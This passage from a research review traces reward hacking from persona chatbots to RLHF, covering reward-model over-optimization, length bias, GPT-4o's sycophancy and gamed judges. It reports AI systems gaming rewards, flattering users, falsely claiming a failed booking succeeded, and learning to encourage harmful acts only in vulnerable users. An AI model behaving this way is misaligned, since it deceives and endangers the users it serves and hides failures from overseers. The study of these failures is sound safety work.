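When Xu and colleagues trained COSPLAY past its usual stopping point, it asked a question in nearly every reply and its performance fell. In RLHF, this kind of decline is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used up to 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

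They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, best-of-$n$, leaves the language model unchanged. It writes $n$ answers, and the one that the small reward model scores highest becomes the output. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL from the original model, the gold scores follow

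$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back to zero at $e$ times that distance, which is about 7.4 times the KL. With invented values of 0.6 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when the KL is 55, and the whole gain has disappeared by a KL of 403. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then predicted the scores well for up to 60,000.

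Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score equals the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped noise. Choosing high-scoring answers then partly means choosing lucky noise, and the share of the measured gain that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gold})}{\text{Var}(\text{gold}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variances, half of any gain in its score is real, so the true reward should keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The "hunting hunting hunting" replies probably have the same cause.

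In this experiment, larger reward models and those trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores. In RCDG, by contrast, Song and colleagues got less varied text when they used a more accurate NLI classifier. These results are compatible because the reward models were learning to predict the gold score itself, while an NLI classifier measures only consistency.

Gao and colleagues also calculate the benefit of periodically replacing the reward model with one trained on new judgements. Using $k$ reward models in succession should raise the final gold score by $\beta d \log k$, up to some limit, but they did not test this. Song and colleagues used a similar idea when they kept retraining RCDG's naturalness classifier.

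COSPLAY's remedy, early stopping, also has a close counterpart in the KL penalty used in chatbot RLHF. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The persona papers contain no comparable curve. Most report only a finished chatbot, and Xu and colleagues detected the decline with F1, a much cruder measure than the gold model. The gold model also makes mistakes. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves can't show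 such errors because the experiment treats the gold score as the truth.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites this work as the closest empirical precedent for its own study. It adds that the same rise and fall occurs when a model learns directly from human preferences, without a separate reward model. Replacing a hand-written reward with human preferences therefore doesn't remove the problem, even when there is no reward model.

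### A habit that stands in for quality

Chatbots trained with RLHF tend to write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

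| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To calculate the third row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. The 2.0% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15.1%.

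The last row shows the results of replacing the reward model with a formula,

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length. The win rates are against the supervised model, and the length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. The judges were language models imitating human annotators, and they may favour long answers themselves.

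But length isn't the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight answers from the supervised model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training lowered the win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages padding with repetition, so the model has to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

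The reward models had learned to rely heavily on length. The WebGPT reward model matched people's choices 61.5% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data so that longer answers were no longer favoured, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Mentioning the persona plays a similar role in Mesgar and colleagues' system, whose consistency score rose almost entirely because the chatbot stated more persona facts. Their appendix includes another conversation with the chatbot trained on consistency alone, in which it plays an aircraft mechanic. When the partner says "sounds cool", it answers "i also fix airplanes" twice and then "i also fix them" twice. Each sentence is grammatical, unlike the "hunting" replies, but Mesgar and colleagues describe the chatbot as "nagging and self-centered".

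The formula that Mesgar and colleagues use makes it clear that the score rises with every persona fact in the reply. WebGPT's developers did not choose to reward longer answers, so researchers had to discover that tendency by testing the reward model.

Long answers and frequent questions are not always faults. A longer answer may contain more information, and PersonaChat users enjoyed a chatbot that asked more questions than people do. These habits do harm when taken too far, and the excess is much harder to spot in a 230-token answer that should have been 100 tokens long than in a chatbot that keeps repeating one word. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

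### Pleasing the partner

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

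The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it gives no reward weights and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

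The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response. None of OpenAI's tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.

The persona systems also combined several rewards, so strengthening one could weaken the effect of another. The closest precedent, though, is a chatbot without a persona, which Jaques and colleagues rewarded for its users' reactions. Those reactions became more positive, but human ratings of the chatbot fell, which revealed the problem. The people who tried the faulty version of GPT-4o liked it, so their ratings could not serve as an independent check.

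### Learning whom to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested the possible effects of training on such ratings. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users, using KTO in repeated rounds and collecting new conversations for each.

In one task, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and who gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them. Although the model had been safety-trained, it learned within a few rounds to encourage them. In another task, a booking tool failed but the user didn't see the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

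Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy task so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that good advice earns a reward of 0.8 from most users and 0.2 from the vulnerable 2%, while encouragement earns 0.1 from most users and 0.9 from the vulnerable ones. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users and gives everyone else good advice then earns a higher average reward than one that treats all users the same way.

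| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.788 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable 2% | 0.802 |

Targeting raises the overall average reward by only 0.014, which a company could easily miss. But the reward from vulnerable users rises from 0.2 to 0.9, so training strongly favours encouraging them.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users. The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried were not reliable either. Adding general safety data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking users out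 of booking instead.

These users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the users' feedback was not always realistic. They also explain that training on paid annotators' choices is less risky in this respect because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. An exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, as they did for Bai and colleagues.

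Some persona systems also learned about their partners, but their rewards did not depend on the partners' approval. Lu and colleagues rewarded a match between the guessed profile and the reply, while P² Bot and COSPLAY earned rewards for what the conversation revealed. These systems had no incentive to find out which partners were easy to please.

Two other dialogue systems come closer to the model of Williams and colleagues, because both exploited a weakness in a simulated partner. The 2017 negotiation chatbots repeated a demand until their fixed partner gave in, and one of the teachers trained with a curiosity reward in 2025 talked students into a different learning style. Unlike the model of Williams and colleagues, neither had to work out which partners had the weakness.

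### A judge's mistakes become the model's habits

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that a judge can be highly accurate in tests and still be a poor source of rewards. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids, using rewards from a classifier trained on a million labelled grids. They had deliberately labelled 500 invalid grids as valid, and these were the only grids that ended in 7.

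The deliberate errors made up just 0.05% of the classifier's training data. The classifier was right on 99.3% of its test set, but it accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model with only supervised training got 74.7% right.

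Similar problems appeared with real data. Pang and colleagues used a classifier to reward a summarizer for being faithful to the source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was seven tokens long, so its scores for anything shorter were unpredictable. After training, more than 90% of the summarizer's summaries had at most two tokens.

In a translation experiment, experts marked errors in machine translations and labeled 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") as correct. After training with a reward based on those labels, the model used an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its translations. In another run, the model overused the word "conduct", writing, for example, that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence". A KL coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times the one Bai and colleagues used, did not prevent the overuse of ellipses.

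The faithfulness reward closely resembles the persona consistency rewards, since both depend on whether one text supports another, but the models took opposite shortcuts. The summarizer wrote almost nothing, which left little for the classifier to find unfaithful. Mesgar and colleagues' chatbot kept mentioning its persona because it received no reward for neutral replies.

The labels in Dialogue NLI were much less reliable than those in the Sudoku experiment. But random errors are less dangerous than consistent ones because they give the model no pattern to exploit. The more worrying errors in Dialogue NLI are the consistent ones caused by its rules for matching sentences by shared words.

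In the experiments of Pang and colleagues, the judge's errors came from its labels or from gaps in its training data, and the model found them by trial and error. The experiments don't show that the judge and the model share the same blind spots. Shared weaknesses are a more plausible concern when a model is judged by a copy of itself, as in the 2026 experiments by Gandhi and colleagues on imitating human replies.

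RCDG had already used supervised updates and a classifier that recognizes generated text, two of the remedies that Pang and colleagues discuss. Shea and Yu later used a third, training on fixed replies. But none of the persona systems regularly collected new human judgements of the chatbot's latest output. Pang and colleagues consider this method effective but expensive, and Bai and colleagues used it in RLHF.

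### Larger models and newer evidence

It is unclear whether larger models exploit rewards more. Pang and colleagues cite experiments in games and simulated control tasks in which more capable agents were better at exploiting flawed rewards. Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they increased their language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters. For both sizes, the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL and the gap between the two reward models' scores was almost the same. But they tested only these two sizes and warned that their formulas might stop working for models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model.

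Experiments by Gandhi and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues show that chat models still exploit their judges in 2026. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the replies that the judge rated as more human than real ones were fluent, so checking for broken language would not have revealed the problem.

Reward hacking also occurs outside chat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) studies models that use tools, and cites reports of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour by other reasoning models. It also cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, in which training models on low-stakes reward hacks led to new kinds of reward hacking and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour. The persona papers did not test whether a chatbot that learns one shortcut also behaves worse in other ways.

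### Early evidence or hindsight?

The persona research arguably gave early evidence of these problems. The best support for this comes from Mesgar and colleagues, who wrote that their work was partly motivated by long-term concerns about language systems not doing what people want. They considered false persona facts relatively harmless and easy to catch, but expected mistakes to become subtler as people used such systems for more important tasks. Their paper appeared at a conference in April 2021, four years before OpenAI released a model whose sycophancy the company's own tests had missed.

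A dialogue model can maximize the consistency reward by repeating persona facts, a problem that its designers recognized and their experiments showed happening. Experiments like these change one part of the reward and compare the results, so they provide stronger evidence about the effect of each change than OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, which describes several changes made together.

Part of the case for hindsight is that the persona systems weren't the first warning of reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues published an example of a language model exploiting a sentiment reward in September 2019, two months before RCDG appeared. Researchers also knew of earlier cases outside language, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race.

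The persona cases don't seem to have been a prominent example of reward hacking. In 2022, Pang and colleagues wrote that researchers had rarely discussed concrete cases of reward gaming in conditional text generation. Their dialogue example was the 2017 negotiation chatbot, even though the experiments with RCDG and the "hunting" chatbot were already public. Similarities are also easy to find when one starts with known RLHF failures and searches the persona papers for matches. Some of the persona failures came from deliberately incomplete rewards, whereas the sycophantic GPT-4o was a finished product.

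The persona experiments are strongest as early evidence of over-optimization and judge errors, because they show the same mechanisms. They are weaker evidence of length bias, since they showed that a reward can turn a superficial habit into a substitute for quality but gave no reason to expect that people's preferences would produce a bias towards length. The resemblance to sycophancy and the targeting of vulnerable users is mostly visible only in hindsight, because none of the six persona systems was rewarded for its partner's approval.
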